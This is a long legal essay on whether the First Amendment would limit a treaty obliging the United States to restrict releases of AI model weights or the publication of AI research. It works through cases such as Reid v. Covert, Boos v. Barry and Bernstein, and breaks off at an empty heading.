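# First Amendment limits on treaties that restrict AI models and AI research publication

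## How US law treats treaties and limits on speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Several proposals for international control of artificial intelligence would have governments stop developers from publishing certain models, or scientists from publishing certain research. By joining such an agreement, the United States would promise other countries to restrict people whom the First Amendment protects. A treaty would not remove that protection, because under Reid v. Covert (1957) treaties must satisfy the Bill of Rights. How much the government could still restrict depends partly on the agreement's form, and much more on what it would forbid and how.

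Suppose a researcher at an American university finds a cheap way to train AI models to discover flaws in software. She wants to post a paper explaining the method, the source code for the training (the program in the form people write and read), and the resulting model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, often many billions of them, and running the model requires both the weights and its architecture. Publishing the weights for anyone to download and run is called an open-weight release. A hospital could use her model to find and patch holes in its systems, but a criminal could use it to break in. Suppose also that the United States has promised other countries to keep models like hers out of general circulation.

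### Treaties, executive agreements and voluntary commitments

In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states. American lawyers use the word more narrowly, according to the Congressional Research Service report *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023). In the American sense, a treaty is an agreement that the executive branch negotiates, two thirds of the Senate approves, and the president ratifies. The Senate can attach conditions to its approval, including reservations, which exclude or change US obligations and which the other side must accept.

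An executive agreement also binds the country under international law, but it does not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress may approve it by ordinary legislation, or the president may rely on an earlier treaty or on the president's own constitutional powers. A voluntary or political commitment is not legally binding. The Helsinki Accords of 1975, which 35 nations signed, were a commitment of this kind, but they still carried political weight.

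Presidents are not entirely free to choose among these forms. When the Senate approved several arms control treaties in the 1990s, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits on American armaments only through the two-thirds process. Whether a cap on AI models counts as a limit on "armaments" is an open question, and a president who wanted to avoid the Senate would presumably argue that it does not.

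None of the three forms would normally stop the researcher from posting her files. A treaty binds the United States as a country, but many treaty provisions are non-self-executing, meaning that American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes implementing legislation. A promise to restrict private developers is especially likely to need legislation because restrictions need penalties, and Mulligan cites lower courts that have treated the creation of criminal liability as a job for Congress alone. The Supreme Court has not settled the point directly. An existing statute might also be sufficient if, for example, the export control laws gave the executive enough power over model weights. Without new legislation or an existing statute, the researcher could publish lawfully, but the United States would be in breach of its obligation to its treaty partners, unless it had made only a voluntary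 commitment.

A treaty can, however, expand the subjects on which Congress may legislate. In Missouri v. Holland (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a statute protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Great Britain, acting for Canada. Two lower courts had struck down similar legislation passed before the treaty as an intrusion on the powers of the states. Some judges and scholars think the decision went too far, but the Court has never overturned it. The decision gives the government little help against a free speech claim, because Justice Holmes stressed that the bird treaty violated no "prohibitory words" in the Constitution, and the First Amendment's "Congress shall make no law" is explicitly prohibitory.

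The conflict is hypothetical for now, because no AI-specific treaty in force obliges the United States to restrict the release of models or the publication of research. The closest is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the United States signed in September 2024. As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Its aim is to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which is quite different from banning the publication of model weights.

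Talks with China have produced political commitments on other subjects. In September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue channel on the risks and benefits of AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In November, after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither account mentions a limit on releasing models or publishing research. A binding limit does not look close, since President Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

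Older international agreements are relevant to the publication of AI models and research but don't directly address it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate their export controls, is voluntary, and its control lists exempt basic scientific research and technology already in the public domain. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons are binding and forbid states from helping anyone acquire such weapons. One could argue that this duty covers a sufficiently dangerous biology model, but neither convention mentions AI models, and the duty is much more general than a rule about who may upload which models.

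### Whom the First Amendment binds

The First Amendment restrains government, including Congress, the executive branch and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, the states, but not private companies. A website can decline to host the researcher's weights, and an AI company can hold an employee to a confidentiality agreement, without violating the First Amendment, even if they limit what the public can read. A purely voluntary industry pledge not to release dangerous models therefore raises no First Amendment problem.

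Compliance has to be truly voluntary, though. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private firms into suppressing speech for the government, and it let a lawsuit proceed against a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop a gun rights group. Under that rule, an official could not threaten the website with an investigation unless it took down the researcher's files, but could probably ask it to remove them and give reasons.

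### How courts test a restriction

When the government restricts an activity, a court first has to decide whether that activity is speech. Publishing a research paper clearly is, but whether sharing code or model weights counts as speech is contested. If the activity is speech, the court then asks whether the law restricts it based on its content, meaning its topic or message.

In Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015), the Supreme Court held that an Arizona town's sign code was content-based, even though the town had no evident wish to censor anyone. The code set different size and timing rules for political signs, ideological signs and signs giving directions to events, so an official had to read a sign to know which rule applied. Content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Usually this means showing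 that no less restrictive measure would work, and most laws fail the test. A statute forbidding papers "on methods of training models to attack computer systems" would be content-based on its face. Preventing attacks on hospitals is surely a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over tailoring. The researcher would ask why the government could not improve the hospitals' security instead, or restrict less than the whole paper.

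Laws that burden speech without aiming at its content get intermediate scrutiny. The leading case is United States v. O'Brien (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse in protest at the Vietnam War, and prosecutors charged him under a 1965 amendment that had made destroying a draft card a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that one act can combine "speech" and "nonspeech" elements, and that a sufficiently important interest in regulating the nonspeech element can justify incidental limits on expression. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. O'Brien* sets out the test that Chief Justice Warren wrote for the majority of seven to one. A regulation survives if it meets four conditions:

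1. It lies within the government's constitutional power.
2. It furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
4. The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than the interest requires.

O'Brien lost because the government needed intact draft cards to run the draft smoothly, whatever he meant by burning his. Later decisions relaxed the fourth condition. Since Ward v. Rock Against Racism (1989), the government has not had to choose the least restrictive means, as long as it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

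Disputes over AI are likely to depend on the third condition. If the government fears what people will learn from reading the researcher's paper, its interest is in suppressing expression, and strict scrutiny applies instead of O'Brien. If it fears what her model will do when someone runs it against a hospital's network, it can say that it is regulating a tool, much as it regulated the draft card, and that her ideas don't concern it. She will answer that she uses the weights to communicate her result to other scientists. Both descriptions can fit the same upload, and the choice between them may well decide the case.

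### Stopping speech before publication

The timing of a speech restriction matters as well as its content. A government can punish someone after publication, or it can prevent publication through a court order or licence requirement, which lawyers call a prior restraint. American courts have presumed prior restraints unconstitutional since Near v. Minnesota (1931), when the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down newspapers as public nuisances. A researcher who risks prosecution under a criminal statute can still publish her paper and argue her case to a jury, and the public can read the paper in the meantime. A prior restraint blocks publication until an official or judge allows it, so the public cannot judge what it is missing.

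The presumption does not rule out every licensing scheme. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, though the state conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because an exhibitor who was refused a license had to go to court himself, with no guarantee of a quick ruling. The Court required what are now called the Freedman safeguards. The censor must promptly either approve the film or go to court, the court must rule promptly, and the censor must prove that the film is unprotected. An AI licensing agency that reviewed the content of proposed publications, took eighteen months over each application and left applicants to sue would fail these requirements.

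Courts review permit rules less strictly when the rules do not depend on the content of speech. Chicago required a permit for park events of more than fifty people. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*, officials had 28 days to decide and could refuse only on thirteen listed grounds, and applicants had a right of appeal. After a recent refusal, a group campaigning to legalise marijuana argued that the ordinance lacked the Freedman safeguards. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), Justice Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that the ordinance did not need them, because none of the thirteen grounds concerned what anyone would say in the park. The Court still required adequate standards to guide officials and effective judicial review, since an official with unlimited discretion can favour friends and refuse critics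 without mentioning content.

Thomas is attractive to anyone designing an AI licence. A permit requirement based on how much computing power was used to train a model would look fairly neutral, but a safety regulator would probably prefer one based on whether the model could explain how to culture a pathogen, which looks much less neutral. Chicago was also managing a park, which only so many people can use at once. The internet has no such limit, so a court might not extend the decision to a licence for uploading files.

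### Four things a treaty might restrict

Proposals to "restrict AI" often group together activities that the First Amendment treats very differently. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) separates them with some care. Mark and Scher are sympathetic to regulation, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They consider approval rules, which require a developer to get permission to train a model, release its weights or offer access to it. They separately consider research classification, a legal rule that makes certain findings secret no matter who produced them.

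A training run is the computation that produces a model. In the example, a cluster of chips works for a few weeks and finishes before the researcher publishes anything, so a limit on training looks most like ordinary regulation of conduct. She could reply that she has nothing to publish without the run, and the Supreme Court has sometimes protected the materials of speech. In Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983), it struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper. But a general cap on computing power would not single out the press as that tax did, and it seems the most likely of the four restrictions to survive.

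With hosted access, the model stays on its developer's servers and users never receive the weights. The researcher might set up a web page where people submit code and read what the model finds. She could screen users, refuse requests and switch the page off, so a regulator could ask for safeguards instead of a ban. But her users read text, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect what people produce with a language model as an extension of their own speech. Rules about who may log in are therefore easier to defend than rules about which answers the model may give.

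An open-weight release cannot be undone, because copies spread and anyone can strip out the safeguards. That gives the government its best reason to act before publication, but restrictions at that stage face the strictest constitutional scrutiny. A treaty that banned release but allowed hosted access would let the government argue that the public could still use the model. Other scientists would object that they could no longer examine its internals, and allowing them to do so is much of why the researcher wanted to share it. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not cover weights, because weights instruct a machine and no human reads them, but other lawyers disagree.

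The research paper has the strongest protection of the four. Mark and Scher, who sympathize with the aim, conclude that classifying AI research would be a "classic" prior restraint, lawful only if the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That is hard to show for a paper whose danger depends on what an unknown reader later builds. The training code falls between the paper and the weights, because her colleagues can read it and a computer can run it. Mark and Scher expect the algorithms in it to count as speech, at least when they come from a university, but are less sure about code that a company treats as its property.

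## Reid v. Covert and Boos v. Barry: treaties tested against the Bill of Rights

If Congress banned the researcher's paper to comply with a treaty, government lawyers could argue that the treaty gave Congress a power it would otherwise lack, or that complying with the treaty was a good enough reason to restrict speech. The Supreme Court rejected a version of the first argument in Reid v. Covert (1957), a murder case. It has never settled how far a treaty obligation can justify restricting speech.

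### Two murder trials without a jury

Reid v. Covert concerned two killings overseas. Clarice Covert killed her husband, a US Air Force sergeant, at an airbase in England, and Dorothy Smith killed her husband, an Army officer, in Japan. Both women were civilians, but American military law covered anyone "accompanying the armed forces" abroad, so courts-martial tried them for murder and sentenced them to life in prison.

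A 1942 executive agreement let American military courts take exclusive jurisdiction over crimes that American servicemen or their dependents committed in Britain. In return, the United States agreed that those courts would be willing and able to punish offences against British law. A similar arrangement applied in Japan. The Constitution guarantees civilians a grand jury indictment and a jury trial for serious federal crimes, but a court-martial has no jury, and an officer typically appoints its members from among his own subordinates.

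A military appeals court overturned Covert's conviction because of errors concerning her insanity defence. While she awaited a second court-martial, a federal district court ordered her release. Smith was in a federal prison in West Virginia, and her father sued for her release and lost.

In June 1956 the Supreme Court ruled for the government in both cases. Three justices dissented, and Justice Frankfurter reserved his opinion. A year later, after a rehearing, the Court reversed itself by six votes to two. Justice Harlan changed sides, explaining that the first decision had come too soon after the argument for him to reflect properly. According to a teaching text from Oxford University Press, Justice Reed had retired by then, and Justice Brennan, who had replaced Justice Minton, voted for the women.

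### What Justice Black said about treaties

Justice Black wrote the lead opinion, which Chief Justice Warren and Justices Douglas and Brennan joined. The government had argued that Congress could authorise these trials because they were "necessary and proper" for carrying out the agreements with Britain and Japan. A lawyer defending an AI statute that implemented a treaty might well make the same argument. Black answered that "no agreement with a foreign nation can confer power" on any branch of government to act free from the Constitution's restraints.

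Justice Black concluded that the Supremacy Clause does not exempt treaties from the Constitution, although its wording could be read that way. The clause makes statutes supreme law if they are made "in Pursuance" of the Constitution, but treaties if they are made "under the Authority of the United States". Black wrote that the drafters used different wording for treaties to preserve those the country had made before the Constitution existed, including the peace treaties that ended the Revolutionary War, and that nothing in their debates suggested a wider purpose.

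Black also objected that the government's view would let the president and two thirds of the Senate in effect amend the Bill of Rights by themselves, through a treaty. Amending the Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Congress can also override a treaty, as a matter of domestic law, by passing a later statute. Since that statute would have to obey the Constitution, it would make little sense to exempt the treaty.

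The agreement with Britain was an executive agreement, and Black noted that such an agreement could hardly rank above a treaty. A president who avoided the Senate by making an AI agreement in that form would therefore have no stronger defense against a free speech claim than a treaty would provide.

The government's most promising precedent was Missouri v. Holland, a case about a migratory bird treaty. Black distinguished it because it involved a different kind of constitutional limit. The bird treaty raised a question under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers the Constitution does not delegate to the national government. The states and the people did delegate the power to make treaties, so the Tenth Amendment does not block a valid one. The right to a jury trial, like the freedom of speech, limits what the government may do to a person even when it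 uses a delegated power.

Someone who thinks that advanced AI is unusually dangerous may find this too rigid. Black wrote in 1957 that the country could amend the Constitution if foreign commitments ever became impossible to reconcile with it. He observed that the states had taken less than two years on average to ratify an amendment, and only ten months to repeal Prohibition. This is less reassuring now, because the most recent amendment, on congressional pay, became law in 1992, about two centuries after Congress proposed it.

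### How far the plurality binds

Black's opinion is a plurality because it had the support of only four of the eight participating justices. Frankfurter and Harlan provided the other two votes for the result on much narrower grounds. They agreed that the military could not try civilian dependents for capital crimes in peacetime, but Harlan thought courts-martial might be acceptable for lesser offences. He wanted to ask whether applying each constitutional guarantee in a particular place abroad would be "impracticable and anomalous."

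Neither of them adopted Black's passage on treaties. Justice Clark, who dissented with Justice Burton, denied that the cases raised any question about treaties and the Constitution. He also complained that the Court had produced no majority opinion and had given Congress no authoritative guidance on what it could do next.

Under Marks v. United States (1977), a lower court applying a fragmented Supreme Court decision should generally follow the narrowest ground that supported the result. In Reid, that ground concerned capital trials of civilian dependents. The Court extended the result to non-capital crimes in 1960, but that did not make the treaty passage a holding. A lower court applying Reid alone could therefore say that Black's statements about treaties did not strictly bind it.

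It would be a weak basis for an AI publication ban, though. Neither Frankfurter nor Harlan suggested that a treaty could displace the Bill of Rights, and Harlan said that relying on the country's inherent "sovereign powers" in foreign affairs begged the question. Black was also repeating what the Court had said in Geofroy v. Riggs (1890), that the treaty power does not extend to what the Constitution forbids. Most importantly, a majority of the Court later quoted Black's sentence with approval in Boos v. Barry, a free speech case.

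### Protest signs outside embassies

In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a 1938 act of Congress that restricted protest near embassies in Washington. The act's "display clause" banned signs within 500 feet of an embassy if they tended to bring the foreign government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". A "congregation clause" made it an offence for three or more people to gather within the same distance and refuse a police order to disperse. Bridget Brooker and Michael Boos wanted to stand outside the Soviet embassy with signs reading "RELEASE SAKHAROV", after the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, and "SOLIDARITY". J. Michael Waller wanted to carry a sign reading "STOP THE KILLING" near the Nicaraguan embassy.

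The government could cite Article 22 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which requires a host country to take "all appropriate steps" to protect embassies from intrusion, damage and "impairment of [their] dignity". In the D.C. Circuit's *Finzer v. Barry* (1986), an earlier stage of the same dispute, it also had sworn statements from two State Department officials that other countries' treatment of American diplomats depended partly on how Washington treated theirs. The officials predicted that weakening the law would damage relations and endanger Americans abroad. The protesters filed no declarations in response, and Judge Bork, writing for a divided panel, upheld both clauses. The federal government defended the law again before the Supreme Court in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* (1987), which presented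 the dignity of foreign missions as a compelling interest.

Justice O'Connor first concluded that the display clause was content-based because it banned a whole category of speech. Its defenders had argued that American officials were not choosing which opinions to allow, since each foreign government's policies determined which signs were critical of it. She answered that the clause still banned the whole category. The defenders also argued that the law addressed only a "secondary effect" of the signs, because it aimed at compliance with international law. She rejected this because the supposed injury to an ambassador's dignity came directly from reading the sign. Only Justices Stevens and Scalia joined this part of her opinion, but Justices Brennan and Marshall agreed that the clause was content-based, which made five votes on the point.

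An AI treaty could raise a similar issue if an international agency kept a list of training methods that nobody was allowed to publish. The United States could hardly avoid strict scrutiny by saying that foreign experts had written the list. A later cyberattack is a better candidate for a "secondary effect" than offense to an ambassador, though probably not if the attacker has to learn the method from the paper.

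Writing now for a majority of five, O'Connor then considered the treaty duty as a reason for the law. She accepted that the United States has a "vital national interest" in complying with international law, and she called the interest in protecting diplomats "powerful indeed". But she quoted Black's sentence from Reid, described its principle as well established, and concluded that recognition in international law does not automatically make an interest "compelling" under the First Amendment. She declined to decide whether international law could ever require a different free speech analysis.

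She could leave that open because the display clause was not narrowly tailored. Congress had written another federal statute to carry out the country's international obligations, and it punished people who intimidated, coerced, threatened or harassed foreign officials anywhere in the United States except Washington. The 1972 version also restricted picketing, but Congress repealed that part in 1976 because of First Amendment concerns. If the milder law satisfied the treaty in New York, which reportedly had more foreign missions than Washington, it was difficult to see why Washington needed the ban. Congress had also suggested in 1986 that the city reconsider its law.

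The Court upheld the congregation clause by a vote of eight to none. Read literally, the clause would have let the police break up almost any gathering near an embassy. But the appeals court had narrowed it to groups that directed their activity at the embassy, and only when the police reasonably believed that the group threatened the embassy's security or peace. With those limits, the clause regulated conduct near embassies and did not prohibit peaceful protest.

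Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justices White and Blackmun would also have upheld the display clause, for Bork's reasons. Three of the eight justices would thus have accepted a ban on political signs, based partly on the treaty duty. Under the majority's method, however, a challenger to an AI statute could point to a milder measure that Congress or another treaty member has already treated as sufficient. If another country met the same obligation by screening downloads, for example, the American government would have to explain why it needed a complete ban.

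### Reservations that protect speech

The United States has usually tried to deal with such conflicts before ratification by attaching reservations. The clearest examples are its reservations to human rights treaties, some of which require governments to ban speech that American courts protect.

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) requires countries to prohibit propaganda for war, as well as advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. American law is much more permissive. Under Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the government can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992 with a reservation stating that Article 20 "does not authorize or require legislation or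 other action" that would restrict speech and association protected by its Constitution and laws.

Article 4 of the convention on racial discrimination goes further in some respects, requiring countries to criminalise the spreading of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred and to prohibit organisations that promote racial discrimination. In its 1994 reservation, the United States declared that it "does not accept any obligation under this Convention" to restrict the freedoms of speech, expression and association, "to the extent that they are protected" by American law. The reservation mentions Article 4 and Article 7, which deals with education and culture.

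The reservation to the Genocide Convention is the broadest. Article III requires states to punish direct and public incitement to genocide, among other acts. When it ratified the convention in 1988, the United States stated that nothing in the convention requires or authorises action "prohibited by the Constitution of the United States as interpreted by the United States". Several European governments objected, including the Netherlands, which complained that the reservation left the extent of the American commitment uncertain.

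This complaint would have more force against an AI treaty. Declining to ban racist pamphlets mostly affects people in the United States, but if the government declines to stop an open-weight release, people in every other member country can download the model. A reservation excluding all constitutionally protected publication could therefore remove much of what the other governments wanted from the treaty, especially if American courts later decided that weights are speech.

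The other governments might also refuse to allow the reservation. International law rules out reservations incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, and negotiators can prohibit reservations altogether, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its main articles. Negotiators could instead write a constitutional exception into the treaty text, which would at least let every government know what it was accepting before it signed.

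### When a court's ruling puts the country in breach

Suppose the United States ratified an AI treaty without any exception, Congress passed implementing legislation, and the Supreme Court struck down the part that covered the researcher's paper. She could then publish it, but the United States would still be bound by its promise to the other members, because a domestic court cannot cancel an international obligation.

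Under Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country may not use its internal law "as justification for its failure to perform a treaty". The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. The State Department nevertheless regards many of its provisions as customary international law, which binds even countries that have not joined the convention.

Article 46 contains a narrow exception. A country can challenge its own consent to a treaty if giving that consent violated its internal law on competence to conclude treaties. The violation must have been "manifest", meaning objectively evident to any other country acting normally and in good faith, and the rule violated must have been of fundamental importance.

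Article 46 probably does not cover a limit on what a country may promise, even one as fundamental and widely known as the First Amendment. It is mainly about who has authority to commit a country, for instance when a president skips a required vote in the legislature. International judges have also been reluctant to make governments study each other's constitutions. In Cameroon v. Nigeria (2002), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) rejected Nigeria's argument that a boundary declaration was invalid because Nigeria's ruling military council had never ratified it. The court said that countries have no general duty to keep up with constitutional developments elsewhere.

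The United States can be bound under international law by an obligation that its own courts will not enforce. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States had violated the rights of a group of Mexican prisoners to consular assistance, and it required American courts to review their convictions and sentences. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the ruling created an international obligation, but held that it was not enforceable domestic law without action by Congress. Texas executed José Medellín that August, and the ICJ later found the United States in breach of its order to prevent the execution. Congress could have made the ruling enforceable by passing legislation, but no ordinary statute could remove a First Amendment obstacle.

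The other members of an AI treaty could respond by renegotiating, seeking compensation or, if the breach was serious enough, suspending their own obligations. If they suspended them, one successful lawsuit by an American developer could weaken limits on developers in other countries.

### Who can claim the right

A foreign developer might not be able to bring that lawsuit. Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2020) concerned a law that required recipients of American funding for work against HIV and AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2013 that this requirement violated the First Amendment rights of American organisations. The organisations then argued that the government should not impose it on their foreign affiliates either, because the affiliates often shared their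 names and logos.

Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a 5–3 majority, disagreed. He reasoned that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution, and that a separately incorporated affiliate is legally distinct from its American partner. Foreign organisations operating abroad therefore had no First Amendment rights. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that the case was about the American organisations, because the public would attribute the affiliates' statements to them.

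An AI laboratory incorporated and based in Paris could therefore not use the First Amendment to challenge American measures against its publications in France. The same would probably be true of an American company's separately incorporated French subsidiary, although the parent could still claim a right to publish the material itself. The researcher would have a stronger claim than the laboratory or the subsidiary if she posted her paper while visiting Paris. The women in Reid were also American citizens abroad, and Black insisted that they kept their constitutional protection against their own government. French law would also apply to the researcher, and she could not use the First Amendment as a defence to a French prosecution.

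Foreign nationals who live in the United States have more protection than the Paris laboratory. The Supreme Court said in Bridges v. Wixon (1945) that resident aliens have freedom of speech, so a Chinese graduate student in California could challenge a ban on publishing her research.

Americans may also have a right to receive what foreigners send them. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. An American who wanted to read the Paris laboratory's papers could rely on Lamont, even though the laboratory had no First Amendment claim of its own. Whether Lamont would also cover downloading the laboratory's model weights depends on whether weights are speech.

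### Can a treaty strengthen the government's case?

One can accept everything Black said and still make the most serious argument for treaty-based restrictions, which is that the treaty is evidence that a restriction is needed. Without an agreement, banning the researcher's release might accomplish very little, because a foreign laboratory could publish a similar model a month later. With one, other governments might restrain their own developers only as long as the United States restrains her. A restriction that was pointless for one country acting alone could then become effective, and perhaps necessary.

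Reid does not refute this argument, because the government would not be claiming any power exempt from the Constitution. Boos does not rule it out either. The district judge in that case thought that few interests were "more compelling" than meeting international obligations and protecting American representatives abroad, and the Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that the interest might be compelling. Courts also tend to defer to the executive on foreign affairs, as the Supreme Court did in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010). Chief Judge Wald, who dissented from Bork's ruling in the D.C. Circuit, accepted that courts owe some deference but wanted them to check whether an international obligation was really at stake and whether the law restricted speech as little as possible.

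A general appeal to the importance of honouring treaties is unlikely to be enough. In Gonzales v. O Centro (2006), a religious group wanted to use hoasca, a sacramental tea containing the hallucinogen DMT. The group relied on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and the least restrictive means. The government cited its duties under a 1971 United Nations convention on psychotropic substances. The Supreme Court agreed that the convention covered the tea but found the government's evidence insufficient. The government had submitted only two State Department affidavits about the general importance of honouring treaties and leading the fight against drugs, with no evidence of the international consequences of exempting this group.

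The ruling left the government some room to bring a stronger case. *O Centro Espirita and Charming Betsy* (Opinio Juris, 2006) pointed out that the Court did not rule out treaty compliance as a compelling interest. The Pew Research Center (2006) noted that the decision concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the government could still try to prove its case in the lower court. To defend an AI ban, the government might offer a diplomatic record showing that a particular country would resume open-weight releases if the United States allowed the release in dispute.

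Golan v. Holder gives the government some support, because the U.S. Supreme Court (2012) upheld a law that implemented a treaty and limited what people could publish or perform. The law restored copyright in foreign works that had been in the American public domain. Orchestra conductors, musicians and publishers who had freely used those works challenged the law under the First Amendment. In explaining why Congress had acted, the Court described the risk of World Trade Organization enforcement proceedings, which could lead to tariffs or other retaliation.

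But the majority rejected the free speech claim without relying on the treaty. It relied on copyright law's existing protections for speech, such as fair use, and found no reason for special First Amendment concern about works that had once been in the public domain. It therefore did not apply strict scrutiny. A ban on papers about a particular AI technique would have no comparable tradition to support it.

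If a treaty promise alone could create a compelling interest, the president and the Senate could give up speech rights in a treaty and then cite that treaty as the justification. This circular reasoning would allow, in another form, the unauthorised amendment that Black objected to. A court could avoid the problem by giving weight to the underlying danger and to proven effects on other countries' cooperation, but none to the promise itself.

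The treaty's wording would also matter. In Boos, the convention required only "appropriate" steps, and Congress had already taken them through a milder law. If an AI treaty flatly required every member to ban certain publications, no milder law would comply, and the Court might have to answer the question O'Connor left open.

The researcher could reply that the United States agreed to that wording when it could have asked for an exception. Her lawyers might cite the drug convention from *O Centro*. The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged in its brief in that case that the United States had attached a reservation to the convention for peyote use by Indian tribes. Her lawyers might also cite Justice Breyer's dissent in *Golan v. Holder*. According to Vile (2017), Breyer thought Congress should have used the less restrictive methods of compliance available under the copyright convention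 itself. If American negotiators had never asked for a similar exception for research papers, the government would struggle to show that banning her paper was the least restrictive option.

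## Bernstein, Junger and Corley: when source code counts as speech

Arguments about tailoring and treaty compliance matter only if the government is restricting speech, and the researcher's training code is less certain to count as speech than her paper is. American courts first faced this question in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption programs as munitions and required a licence to export them or post them online.

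Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A State Department official told the courts that foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers would use encryption software to hide their communications from American intelligence. The same software could also protect credit card numbers and private email.

### What Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein designed an encryption system called Snuffle. He built it around a one-way hash function, which turns an input into a short, fixed-length output from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, because anyone could use Snuffle's method to turn a publicly available hash function into an encryption system. He described the method in a paper with equations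 and in two programs written in C.

In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could post the code for Snuffle to an internet discussion group on cryptography. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence. He spent much of the next year trying to find out which parts of his work the rules covered, and sued in February 1995. That June, the department said that his paper had not needed a licence after all. It still claimed control over the programs and over English instructions that translated them almost word for word.

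Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case in April 1996. Brockmeier (2003) writes in *Bernstein wins, sort of* that this was the first ruling to recognise source code as speech under the First Amendment. She saw "no meaningful difference" between a computer language and German or French. Eight months later, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (Patel, 1996), she held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint.

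By then President Clinton had moved regulation of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which issued its own rules. Bernstein challenged those too, and in August 1997 Patel reached the same conclusion. She suspended her order within days. The Department of Justice's *Judge Stays Order in Encryption Case* (1997) announced that during any appeal she would limit the order's effect to Bernstein and his own program.

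### The licensing rules

Under the Commerce rules, posting encryption software on a website counted as exporting it unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners out. Showing it to a foreign national inside the United States also counted as an export, now called a deemed export. Other software was exempt if it was already public, came from fundamental research or was available abroad, but none of these exceptions applied to encryption software.

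Exporters needed a licence to send encryption code abroad on a floppy disk, but not to send the same code in a printed book. The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that a machine could easily scan.

Officials judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the matter to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could appeal within the department, which promised an answer "within a reasonable time", but they could not ask a court to review the final decision.

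### Why the Ninth Circuit panel called source code expressive

The government appealed, and Judges Fletcher, Bright and Nelson ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (May 1999). He had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a licensing scheme as a whole without waiting for officials to refuse a licence. In a 1988 case about newspaper racks, the Supreme Court had allowed such challenges if officials had wide discretion and the scheme was closely enough connected to expression. Officials clearly had wide discretion here, so the dispute was about whether source code is expression.

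Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority in Bernstein, began with how programmers use source code. They write it in a form that other people can read, and a program called a compiler must translate it into object code before a computer can run it. Cryptographers had testified that they used source code to state their methods precisely and to let colleagues test them. Fletcher compared this to mathematicians' use of equations.

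One witness, the MIT professor Harold Abelson, explained the point with an ancient method for finding square roots. To approximate the square root of 2, one can start with a guess of 1, divide 2 by the guess to get 2, and average 1 and 2 to get 1.5. Repeating the process with 1.5 gives about 1.417, close to the true value of about 1.414. Unlike a definition of a square root, these steps explain how to find one. Abelson wrote them out as a short program, which is both a statement of the method and a way to carry it out.

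The government did not seriously dispute that cryptographers used code this way. It argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can make a computer act without conveying any information to the user, and that the rules targeted only this function. Fletcher first answered that source code cannot control a computer until someone compiles it. This is not very convincing because, as the dissent pointed out, compiling may take only a few keystrokes.

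Her second, stronger answer was that if any direct function were enough to remove First Amendment protection, the government could license ordinary speech as soon as computers could follow spoken commands. People now direct AI systems in plain English, so her example is no longer hypothetical.

### Why the licence scheme failed

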